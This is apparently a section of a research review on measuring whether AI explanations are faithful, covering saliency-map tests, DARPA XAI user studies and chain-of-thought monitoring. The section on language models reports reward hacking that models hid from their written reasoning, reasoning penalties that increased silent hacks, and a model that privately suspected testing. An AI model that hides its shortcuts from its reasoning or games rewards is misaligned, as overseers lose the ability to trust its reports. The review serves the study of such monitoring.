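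The RISE paper introduced two automatic scores for testing a map that ranks pixels by their importance to a classifier's output. To compute the deletion score, software blacks out the picture a few pixels at a time, starting with the most important, and records the classifier's probability for the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good, since removing the pixels the classifier relies on should make the probability fall early. For the insertion score, the software starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a high area is good.

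Suppose that the runway and the wings each fill half of a photograph, and that the network gives a probability of 1 when the runway is visible and 0 when it is not. If a map ranks the runway first, the probabilities after deleting 0%, 50% and 100% of the pixels are 1, 0 and 0, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.25. If a map ranks the wings first, the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.75. If the blurred copy hides the runway, the insertion scores are 0.75 for the runway map and 0.25 for the wings map. The runway map is the faithful one, and it scores better on both tests regardless of which map an analyst would find more convincing.

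Petsiuk and colleagues used pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to compare RISE with Grad-CAM and two other methods. One of these slides a square patch over the picture and records how the output changes. The other, LIME, varies the picture at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. For the ResNet50 network, the scores were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
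|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also had the best scores for VGG16. The comparison favors it somewhat, though, because the deletion test darkens parts of a picture, which is also how RISE makes its maps. Another limitation is that both scores use only the order of the pixels, so a map that gives the wings almost as much importance as the runway scores the same as a map that gives them none.

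*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extended the two scores to software that locates objects in a picture, which is closer to what an analyst of satellite photographs would use. The test measures how closely the detector's output for the partly hidden picture matches its original detection, instead of measuring the class probability.

### Measuring the size of the change

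Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that takes account of the importance values as well as their order. If an explanation assigns each input a number, those numbers imply how far the model's score should fall when someone removes a particular input. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the implied fall and the actual one:

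INFD = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here x is the input, f is the model's score, and Φ is the list of importance values. I is the change the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over all the changes the tester tries. I · Φ multiplies each part of the change by the importance value for that part of the input and adds up the results.

In the aircraft example, suppose the network's score is 2 × runway + 0 × wings. Both inputs are 1, so the score is 2. The tester removes one input at a time and compares two explanations. The faithful explanation, (2, 0), gives all the importance to the runway, and the false one, (0, 2), gives it all to the wings.

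| | Remove runway | Remove wings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in score | 2 | 0 | |
| Fall implied by (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | |
| Squared gap for (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Fall implied by (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | |
| Squared gap for (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | **4** |

An explanation that splits the credit evenly, (1, 1), is wrong by 1 each time and has an infidelity of 1.

In the earlier version of this example, the rule "aircraft if there are wings" had perfect fidelity because every test picture had either both a runway and wings or neither. Measuring infidelity exposes the false explanation because the tester removes one feature without the other. If the tester only removes both together, the score falls by 2, as all three explanations imply, so all three have an infidelity of 0.

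The result therefore depends on which changes the tester tries. Yeh and colleagues proved that several established explanation methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient is best when the changes are tiny, and a method that hides inputs one by one is best when the tester removes one input at a time. They also derived a new explanation that is optimal for removing square patches. In that test on ImageNet, its infidelity was 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other methods. They acknowledge that it was bound to do well on the measure it optimizes.

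Their second measure, sensitivity, is how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Lower is better, because an analyst would reasonably distrust a map that moved from the runway to the wings after an invisible change in the picture. But an explanation that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity and explains nothing, so sensitivity is only useful alongside infidelity. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the input usually lowered both. On pictures of handwritten digits, this reduced the infidelity of the gradient from 4.12 to 1.84.

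### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers and kept the image the same. The randomized network can no longer recognize anything, so a saliency map that explained the original network's decisions should change substantially. If the map stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

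The researchers ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks that classify pictures of digits and clothing. In one experiment, they randomized the weights cumulatively from the output layer to the input layer, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In another, they randomized one layer at a time. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original by eye and with several similarity measures.

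In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of those labels right. The networks could do this only by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

| Method | How it works | Result |
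|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last layer's feature maps by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values while computing the gradient | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Multiply the pixels by gradients | Mixed |

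For the mixed group, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. But the maps still looked much like the originals, because multiplying the picture by almost anything leaves traces of the picture. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized the weights in several blocks.

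Guided Grad-CAM failed the test and plain Grad-CAM passed, even though a user would probably prefer Guided Grad-CAM's detailed picture to plain Grad-CAM's blurred patch. Adebayo and colleagues suggest this is because the maps that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, standard software that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Objects have edges, so such a map looks reasonable whatever the network has learned.

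Later researchers repeated the test with broadly similar results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomized weights. Yeh and colleagues randomized the final layer of a ResNet50. The rank correlation between old and new maps was low for every method, at 0.10 to 0.18, when they kept the signs of the values. When they ignored the signs, it was 0.57 to 0.62 for the gradient-based methods and 0.28 for their own low-infidelity explanation.

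Passing the test, however, shows only that the maps depend on the model. A map that depended on the weights in some arbitrary way would also change when the weights did, even if it didn't correctly explain the decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image classifier and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

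### Changing the game instead of the picture

Researchers often use saliency maps to support broader claims about what an AI agent is trying to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an account of what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested. One was that the agent had noticed a diver in a game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could refute that.

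To test a claim, Atrey and colleagues first wrote it in a standard form that named what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned and how the agent should therefore behave. They then changed the state of the game and checked whether the highlighting changed accordingly. They made these changes in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can move each object. This avoids a weakness of covering up pixels, because the game itself draws the altered scene.

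The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at tunnels. Saliency maps seemed to support this because they had high values around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested the explanation by moving the tunnel, since an agent that recognized tunnels should also respond to one on the other side of the screen. They mirrored the bricks alone, mirrored them together with the ball and paddle, and shifted the wall sideways by various amounts. The high values did not follow the tunnel, so the researchers concluded that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle accounted for the highlighting.

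The researchers made three types of saliency map for each altered state: one using gradients, one blurring small regions, and one hiding whole objects. From case studies in the games Breakout and Amidar, they concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but should not count as explanations of its behavior.

The Breakout result is evidence against people's interpretation of the map. The map may still have correctly shown which pixels affected the agent's choice in the original scene. But DARPA's test operator, who has to predict what a drone will do in new conditions, would be relying on the interpretation. The method is harder to use outside games because it needs a simulator whose contents researchers can edit.

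The XAI program funded at least some of this work on faithfulness. It partly funded the RISE paper, which is the source of the deletion and insertion scores. Yeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon, acknowledge a DARPA contract without naming the program, although Carnegie Mellon led one of the program's teams. The Atari study came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Charles River Analytics also used Amidar, but this does not show who paid for the study. Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly at Google and list no DARPA funding.

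### Objections to the tests

Like RISE itself, the deletion and insertion tests use partly hidden pictures, which are unlike those in the training data. The network's score may therefore fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing part mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. To reduce this risk, they started the insertion test from a blurred picture, which raised every method's scores. For deletion, they still replaced pixels with a constant color, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The scores therefore depend partly on how the tester hides the pixels.

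*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is preferable to insertion because deletion starts from the real picture, while insertion, in the version it tests, starts from a black one. This helps only with the early steps, since a deletion test also ends with a mostly black picture. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares instead of scattered pixels, whose values neighboring pixels would largely reveal, and add noise to the replacement values. They also mention a proposal by other researchers to remove the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain the network. The altered pictures then resemble the network's training data, but the retrained network is not the one whose decisions needed explaining.

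The tests can also rank the same methods differently. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied deletion and insertion to a range of methods. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, while DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which both trace the output back through the network's layers, scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, those two had the best score, 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE. XRAI had the second-best insertion score, 0.40, but one of the worst deletion scores, 0.086.

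*Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that sharp maps do better on deletion because they concentrate on the few pixels whose loss lowers the model's score most, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring back useful secondary information early. A developer who reports only one of the two metrics can therefore choose the one that favors their method.

Guided backpropagation is a more serious case of disagreement. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results, its infidelity was 0.15, better than the plain gradient's 0.25, but it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, which the plain gradient passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also warns that methods can perform very well on other measures and still fail these tests.

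Researchers could settle such disputes if they knew the correct explanation. They rarely do for real networks, but they can construct a task in which they do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. A correct map should highlight a different object for each network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both produced such maps, which also looked different from those of a random network. The paper concluded that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task, and that the test gives no reason to prefer either method over the other. A likely reason is that when a picture contains only one object, its outline is a reasonable area to highlight for almost any network.

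Yeh and colleagues built a similar task with pictures of birds and frogs, each next to a caption naming an animal. They trained one network on pictures that always matched the captions, and it learned to use only the picture. They trained a second network after replacing 60% of the pictures at random, and it learned to use only the caption. Then they showed 16 people the maps and asked whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

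| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

With three common methods, people answered a two-choice question at roughly chance level. The explanation with the lowest infidelity helped them a great deal, which suggests that infidelity tracks something useful. But the researchers had designed that explanation around removing the left or right half of the input, which is what they asked people about. An analyst who doesn't suspect the runway would not know which parts to remove.

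The same doubts apply to newer explanations that name a network's internal units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined the scores that researchers use to judge these names and found that many common scores hardly changed after large, deliberate changes to the concept labels. A researcher using one of those scores could accept a badly wrong name for a unit.

### Rudin's case for readable models

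Rudin responds to these difficulties by arguing against the use of post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complicated model on every input. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt both the explanation and the model.

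She also argues that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a picture of a dog produces much the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The deletion test would not fix this, because a map can correctly identify the pixels that matter without showing why they support one label over another.

Rudin's alternative is a model short enough to read. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts have used. Nobody needs an infidelity score for such a model, since anyone can change the age or the number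 of prior offenses and see the new prediction.

Rudin's argument, like her evidence on accuracy, is strongest for structured data. A person can follow a rule about runways only if something has already found the runway in the pixels, usually another neural network, as in the cooking-video system from the University of Texas at Dallas. Some explanations can also be useful even though, as Rudin points out, explanations are sometimes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard of "faithful enough" allows for an explanation that is reliable on a known range of inputs, but developers would have to find that range, and the available tests only partly identify it.

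### Written reasoning in language models

Many defense users now work with language models, whose explanations are text. These models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The written steps are part of the computation because the model processes its own earlier words as it produces each new one. This gives more reason to expect them to be faithful than explanations from a separate component that learned from human descriptions. But the model can also use information it never writes down, and it can write steps that have little influence on its answer.

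Researchers can test for omissions much as they test saliency maps, by changing the input. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

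The same researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn full marks by exploiting a planted clue, a form of reward hacking. The model learned to exploit the clue more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Training can make the omissions more frequent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from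 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought its behavior was improving while it was getting worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, the concern applies to explanations generally, because developers who reward a model for how its reasoning reads may be training it to leave out whatever reads badly. Dragan and Popa cite the episode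 as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even without such a penalty, written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

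### Translating internal activity into text

An alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for a complete account of how a model's mechanisms work. This proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports more success with translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses such tools in some of its monitoring.

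Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this. At each point in its work, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to turn the description back into an activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the process is

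h → description → ĥ

and the training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h. The second copy sees only the description, so the description has to carry information about the original activation. This is a built-in comparison with the model, which ordinary written reasoning lacks.

The comparison is incomplete, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase consistently for something other than its usual meaning. The reconstruction would then be accurate, but the description would mislead a human reader. Even a correct description shows only that the activation contained some information. As with labels for individual units, a further experiment is needed to find out whether the model used that information in its answer.

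The researchers therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it, and the researchers corroborated such findings with independent methods. They also used a benchmark in which an AI agent investigates a model that developers had deliberately misaligned, so the right answer is known in advance, as in the bird and frog task. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Lindsey nevertheless thinks such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.

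## How the program measured explanations with people

The XAI program's formal evaluations were experiments in which people used the systems and their explanations. DARPA had planned to give all the teams in a problem area the same test to compare their techniques directly. The managers soon concluded that they would learn more if the teams tried various approaches on many kinds of problem, so each team designed its own studies.

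This made the results hard to compare. If one team's explanations raised accuracy by ten points on chest images and another's by five in a strategy game, the difference could come from the explanations, the users or the difficulty of the task. In their 2018 measurement guide, Hoffman and colleagues suggested counting how many practice cases a user needs to reach a satisfactory level. They thought this could put different systems on a "level playing field", but it compares only how quickly people learn.

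### Three rounds of experiments

The first round took place in the fall of 2018, and the teams presented their results at a program meeting that winter. The Naval Research Laboratory prepared a template for the round with the psychology team's help. As Gunning and Aha describe it, each team would choose a test problem, train its model and measure the model's accuracy. The team would then add the explanation interface, have users perform a task with the system, and measure how well the explanations worked. Two more rounds followed in the program's second phase.

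The template had four conditions. In the first three, users would work with the system and receive no explanations, an explanation for every output, or partial explanations, which would help show which parts of an explanation mattered. In the fourth, they would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

If the developers of the aircraft classifier ran this experiment with their false explanation about wings, they might find that analysts who saw it worked faster than those who saw only the labels. That would show that the explanation was useful for the task, but none of the four conditions would show that it was false. A fifth group could receive deliberately wrong or empty explanations, like the placebic ones in the Social Security study. If that group were just as satisfied and accurate, the developers would know that their measures did not detect whether an explanation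 was true.

In the final year, the evaluators used an "explanation scoring system" to grade the design of user studies. A team led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory had developed it. The evaluators scored each study's task, subject area, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. They also scored the explanations and the interface, but as parts of the study's design. A study of the false wing explanation could therefore have earned a high score if it had a realistic task, suitable participants and a sound analysis.

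The scoring system was still useful, because a badly designed study reveals little about an explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. The program's managers found that studies of explanations were tricky to design and that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in fields such as experimental psychology.

The evaluation also compared the models' accuracy with that of non-explainable systems. But neither Gunning and Aha's list of measures nor the one in DARPA's call includes a measure of whether the explanation matches the model.

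### A diagram instead of a computational model

DARPA had asked the psychology team to build a computational model of explanation and validate it against the other teams' results. Such a model might have taken a draft explanation and a description of the user, and calculated how much the explanation would improve the user's understanding. Developers could then have compared drafts without recruiting people to test them. This proved too ambitious, so the team instead produced descriptive models, which explained the process in words and diagrams.

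The main diagram shows the team's hypothesis that a good explanation leads to a better mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and appropriate trust. It also shows how each stage is tested: criteria of "goodness" and a satisfaction questionnaire for the explanation, a test of understanding for the mental model, and a test of how well the user and system perform together.

The diagram helped researchers decide what to measure, but they could not use it to predict how much a better explanation would improve performance. It also had no step for comparing the explanation with the system. That step would have fit naturally in the goodness criteria.

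### The goodness checklist

The team uses "goodness" to mean a judgment that independent researchers or experts make by examining an explanation outside its context of use. Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 checklist has seven yes-or-no items, including whether the explanation is satisfying, whether it is "sufficiently complete", and whether it helps the judges know how to use the system.

One checklist item covers how well the explanation conveys the system's accuracy, but an explanation could correctly report that the aircraft network is right 95% of the time and still be wrong about why. A judge can use the checklist to identify an explanation that is vague, thin or useless in practice, but a judge who did not already know about the runway would approve the explanation about wings.

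None of the seven items in the 2018 checklist covers whether an explanation is faithful to the model, although the psychology team knew that this mattered. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) lists "Veridicality or Fidelity" first among goodness criteria from the research literature. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page on the website that collects the program's tools, also includes accuracy "with respect to the thing being explained" as a mark of a good explanation. Adding an item on faithfulness would not have helped much by itself, because a judge cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful. The judge would also have needed the result of a test on the model, such as a deletion or infidelity score.

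### Satisfaction, trust and curiosity

Users who have worked with the system fill out the satisfaction scale by rating eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For example, they rate whether the explanation has sufficient detail and whether it is useful to their goals. The last statement is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. The misled aircraft analyst would agree strongly with this, because she thinks she should trust the network when the wings are clear. The scale accurately records how she feels, and a low score would show that users find an explanation confusing or useless.

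In one of two checks on the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers whether each draft item was essential to measuring satisfaction, and found reasonably high agreement. Most of these people built or studied AI systems, and only one identified as a test pilot, so their answers provide little evidence of what end users would consider essential.

They also asked eight students and junior researchers at their own institute to rate "good" and "bad" explanations of cruise control, phone navigation and hurricane forecasting. The average score was 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad ones. The difference is large, but with so few people it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained both errors and irrelevant details, so the experiment does not show which fault lowered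 the scores.

The bad explanation of hurricane forecasting resembles the one about wings. It stated that computers look up past hurricanes that started in the same place and choose the path that most of them took. This is clear and plausible but wrong, because the forecasting models simulate the atmosphere. A separate score for this explanation would have been informative, but Hoffman and colleagues reported only averages across all three topics. Even a low score would not have settled the matter for AI, because people may know something about weather forecasts that helps them spot the error, while the aircraft analyst has no such knowledge of the network.

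To measure trust, the team recommended eight statements, mostly adapted from earlier questionnaires. They include "I am wary of the [tool]" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time." The team inferred the scale's reliability from its overlap with older scales and did not test the new combination.

A high trust score doesn't show whether the trust is appropriate. Nobody should agree, for example, that an imperfect classifier is correct all the time. Hoffman and colleagues therefore advised researchers to measure trust repeatedly, including after individual outputs, because a single score at the end doesn't show how trust rises and falls. Repeated measurement could show the analyst's trust dropping after the network missed a plane, but only if she found out about the miss. While she was unaware of the errors, it would not reveal that the explanation was false.

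The team also wrote a short curiosity checklist where users mark why they want an explanation, for example because the system surprised them. Hoffman and colleagues warned that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for instance by overwhelming users with details or making it hard to ask questions. The checklist could help researchers notice what puzzles users, but it wouldn't help them notice a false explanation that puzzles nobody.

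### Finding out what users believe

To study mental models, researchers have to get people to express what they think the system is doing. The 2018 guide lists about a dozen methods. Users can think aloud while they work, answer questions afterwards, draw a diagram, sort cards by how closely the concepts on them are related, or choose the explanation closest to their own view. The guide suggests asking users whether they can imagine situations where the system would give wrong answers.

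Researchers can score the replies by splitting them into simple propositions and counting how many also appear in an expert's account. Hoffman and colleagues divide one expert explanation of cruise control into six propositions, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of the six would score 50% for completeness.

The analyst's score depends on where the answer key comes from. Hoffman and colleagues remark that an XAI system's explanation could just as easily serve as the key as an expert's account. If the developers of the aircraft classifier used its own explanation as the key, the analyst would earn full marks for repeating that the network relies on wings. If they first covered parts of the pictures and found that the network relies on the runway, the same answer would earn nothing. An interview can therefore expose a false explanation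 only if someone has already tested the model.

The guide's "glitch detector" task similarly requires researchers to know the correct account in advance, because they plant the errors that users look for in an explanation. The task measures whether users can find these known errors and is not designed to uncover unknown ones in the system's own explanations.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, since performance on one may not match performance on another. They cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better. They also note that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, which makes a user's confidence a poor guide to their understanding.

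### Predicting what the system will do

In prediction tasks, users say what the system will do with new cases, and researchers score their answers against what it does. These tasks are the strongest evidence that the program's methods could test whether an explanation is true, because users score lower when an explanation gives them false beliefs that lead to wrong predictions.

But false beliefs can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose that in 95 of 100 test pictures, the runway and the wings are either both visible or both absent, and the network responds only to the runway. The misled analyst predicts "aircraft" whenever she sees wings, so she is right 95 times. This score would look like excellent understanding even though she is wrong about what the network responds to.

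Her score is 100% minus the share of pictures in which the two features disagree, so it depends on how the researchers choose the pictures:

| Choice of 100 test pictures | Pictures in which runway and wings disagree | Correct predictions by a user who believes in wings | Correct predictions by a user who knows about the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pictures | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Half typical in having both features or neither, half with only one | 50 | 50 | 100 |
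| Only pictures with one feature and not the other | 100 | 0 | 100 |

User studies can often include only a few cases. If the researchers drew 20 pictures at random from the 100 typical ones, there would be a 32% chance that none of them separated the runway from the wings, in which case the misled analyst would get a perfect score.

Hoffman and colleagues wrote that a prediction task needs a clear rationale for its choice of cases. They also wanted users to rate their confidence and justify each prediction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the program by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), likewise recommended combining prediction tasks with interviews. The analyst would explain that she predicted "aircraft" because she saw wings. This would record her false belief, but researchers who shared it would mark it as correct.

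Researchers can choose revealing cases by changing whatever the explanation cites. If it cites an aircraft's wings, they can cover the wings in a picture of an aircraft on a runway and ask the analyst what the network will report. If she predicts "no aircraft" and the network still reports one, the task has exposed a false explanation, even if the researchers never suspected that the network relied on the runway. They could have found this without the analyst by running the network on the altered picture, but her prediction also shows that she believed the explanation.

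Prediction scores can also underrate a faithful explanation that people cannot read, such as a printout of the network's arithmetic. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is false or that it is too hard to use.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that traditional measures of how well people predict an AI system can be misleading. If a drone has dozens of possible routes, for example, marking answers only as right or wrong gives the same score to a user who picks the drone's second-ranked route and one who picks an absurd route. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid and colleagues tried an alternative measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which users the explanations served well and when.

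### Whether good decisions are enough

One could accept all this and still argue that end users need to make good decisions and can leave the mechanism to engineers. People drive safely with mistaken ideas about engines. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which operators controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. On this view, researchers should measure the performance of the user and the system together.

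The 2018 guide proposes several ways to measure how explanations affect people's performance. Researchers can count successful trials within a time limit, compare the results with current practice, or disable the explanations and see what changes. They can also measure how easily users correct the system. These measures can show whether an explanation slows people down or leads them into errors on the test cases.

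In the aircraft example, suppose that wings are visible whenever an aircraft is present, so the network is wrong only in the five pictures that show a runway or wings but not both. An analyst who accepts every output makes 95 correct decisions out of 100. The false explanation causes at most five wrong decisions, and a study might find no harm if the comparison group also follows the network. For these pictures, the reply is nearly right. But she has accepted all five of the network's errors, so her rate of overreliance is 100%. This is hard to see from her total score because the network is rarely wrong.

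Suppose her unit starts monitoring a region where crews often park aircraft on grass, and the two features agree in only 60 of 100 pictures. If she keeps following the network, she will make 40 wrong decisions. The earlier performance test did not reveal this risk, but a faithful explanation would have.

The reply therefore works best where conditions are stable and users quickly learn of their mistakes. It works poorly for DARPA's test operator, who must plan for untried missions. It also conflicts with DARPA's definition of explainable AI, which, as Gunning and Aha report it, includes conveying an understanding of how systems "will behave in the future".

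Interviews with people who work with AI support parts of both positions. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. But the interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. The researchers recruited this small sample through professional contacts, and only four of the interviewees described themselves as having been end users.

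Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 guide also suggests that the "most powerful and direct" test may be how easy it is to get people to adopt a system. Adoption is a worse test of whether an explanation is true than task performance, because people can choose a system because of its explanations before they see its errors. The guide acknowledges that many users may be willing to adopt a system with shallow explanations. Under this test, the law students' approval of a biased bail model after reading a misleading explanation of it would have counted as a success.

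### Which measures would catch a pleasing falsehood

The table applies each measure to an explanation that users like but that names the wrong cause.

| Measure | What it compares | Would it catch the false explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation scoring system | A study's design with standards for research on people | No |
| Goodness checklist | The explanation with an expert's idea of a good one | No, unless the expert already knows how the model works |
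| Satisfaction scale | Nothing outside the user's own opinion | No; the explanation would probably score well |
| Trust scale | Nothing outside the user's own opinion, though repeated ratings show changes | Only indirectly, after users notice errors |
| Curiosity checklist | Nothing outside the user's own reasons for asking | Only indirectly, if something surprises the user and someone investigates |
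| Interviews and diagrams | The user's beliefs with a reference account | Yes, if the reference comes from tests on the model |
| Prediction task | The user's predictions with the model's outputs | Yes, if the cases separate the stated cause from the real one |
| Joint performance | Decisions with the correct answers | Only if the falsehood causes errors on the test cases and there is a suitable comparison group |
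| Adoption | The user's choice of system with the alternatives | No; a pleasing explanation would help the system |

### Later views of the measures

The psychology team kept its basic scheme after the program ended. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the guide, covers the same six subjects: goodness, satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust and joint performance. The team also developed an Explanation Scorecard, which Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) offer to developers as a way to extend their explanations.

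XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* describes the scorecard as a series of levels. Lower-level explanations point to features of a single case, and higher-level ones answer general questions about how the AI works. The distinction is useful, but a higher-level explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, "The network looks for wings, so it will fail in fog" is more informative than a colored patch, but it could still be false. The website's "Methodology" category includes the scorecard, the goodness and curiosity checklists, and the satisfaction scale, but no test of whether an explanation matches the model.

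*Position* (2020), a paper on measuring explanations with templates, accepts satisfaction methods, which rely on users' ratings, for one or a few explanations. But it argues that assessing explanations at scale requires better goodness methods. A system that explains every output may produce thousands of explanations, more than users can rate.

The program made user studies the core of its evaluation, and other reviews suggest that this was rare in explainable AI research. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) bases the result in its title on a review of more than 18,000 papers, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked. Three earlier reviews that it discusses covered 23, 25 and 300 papers.

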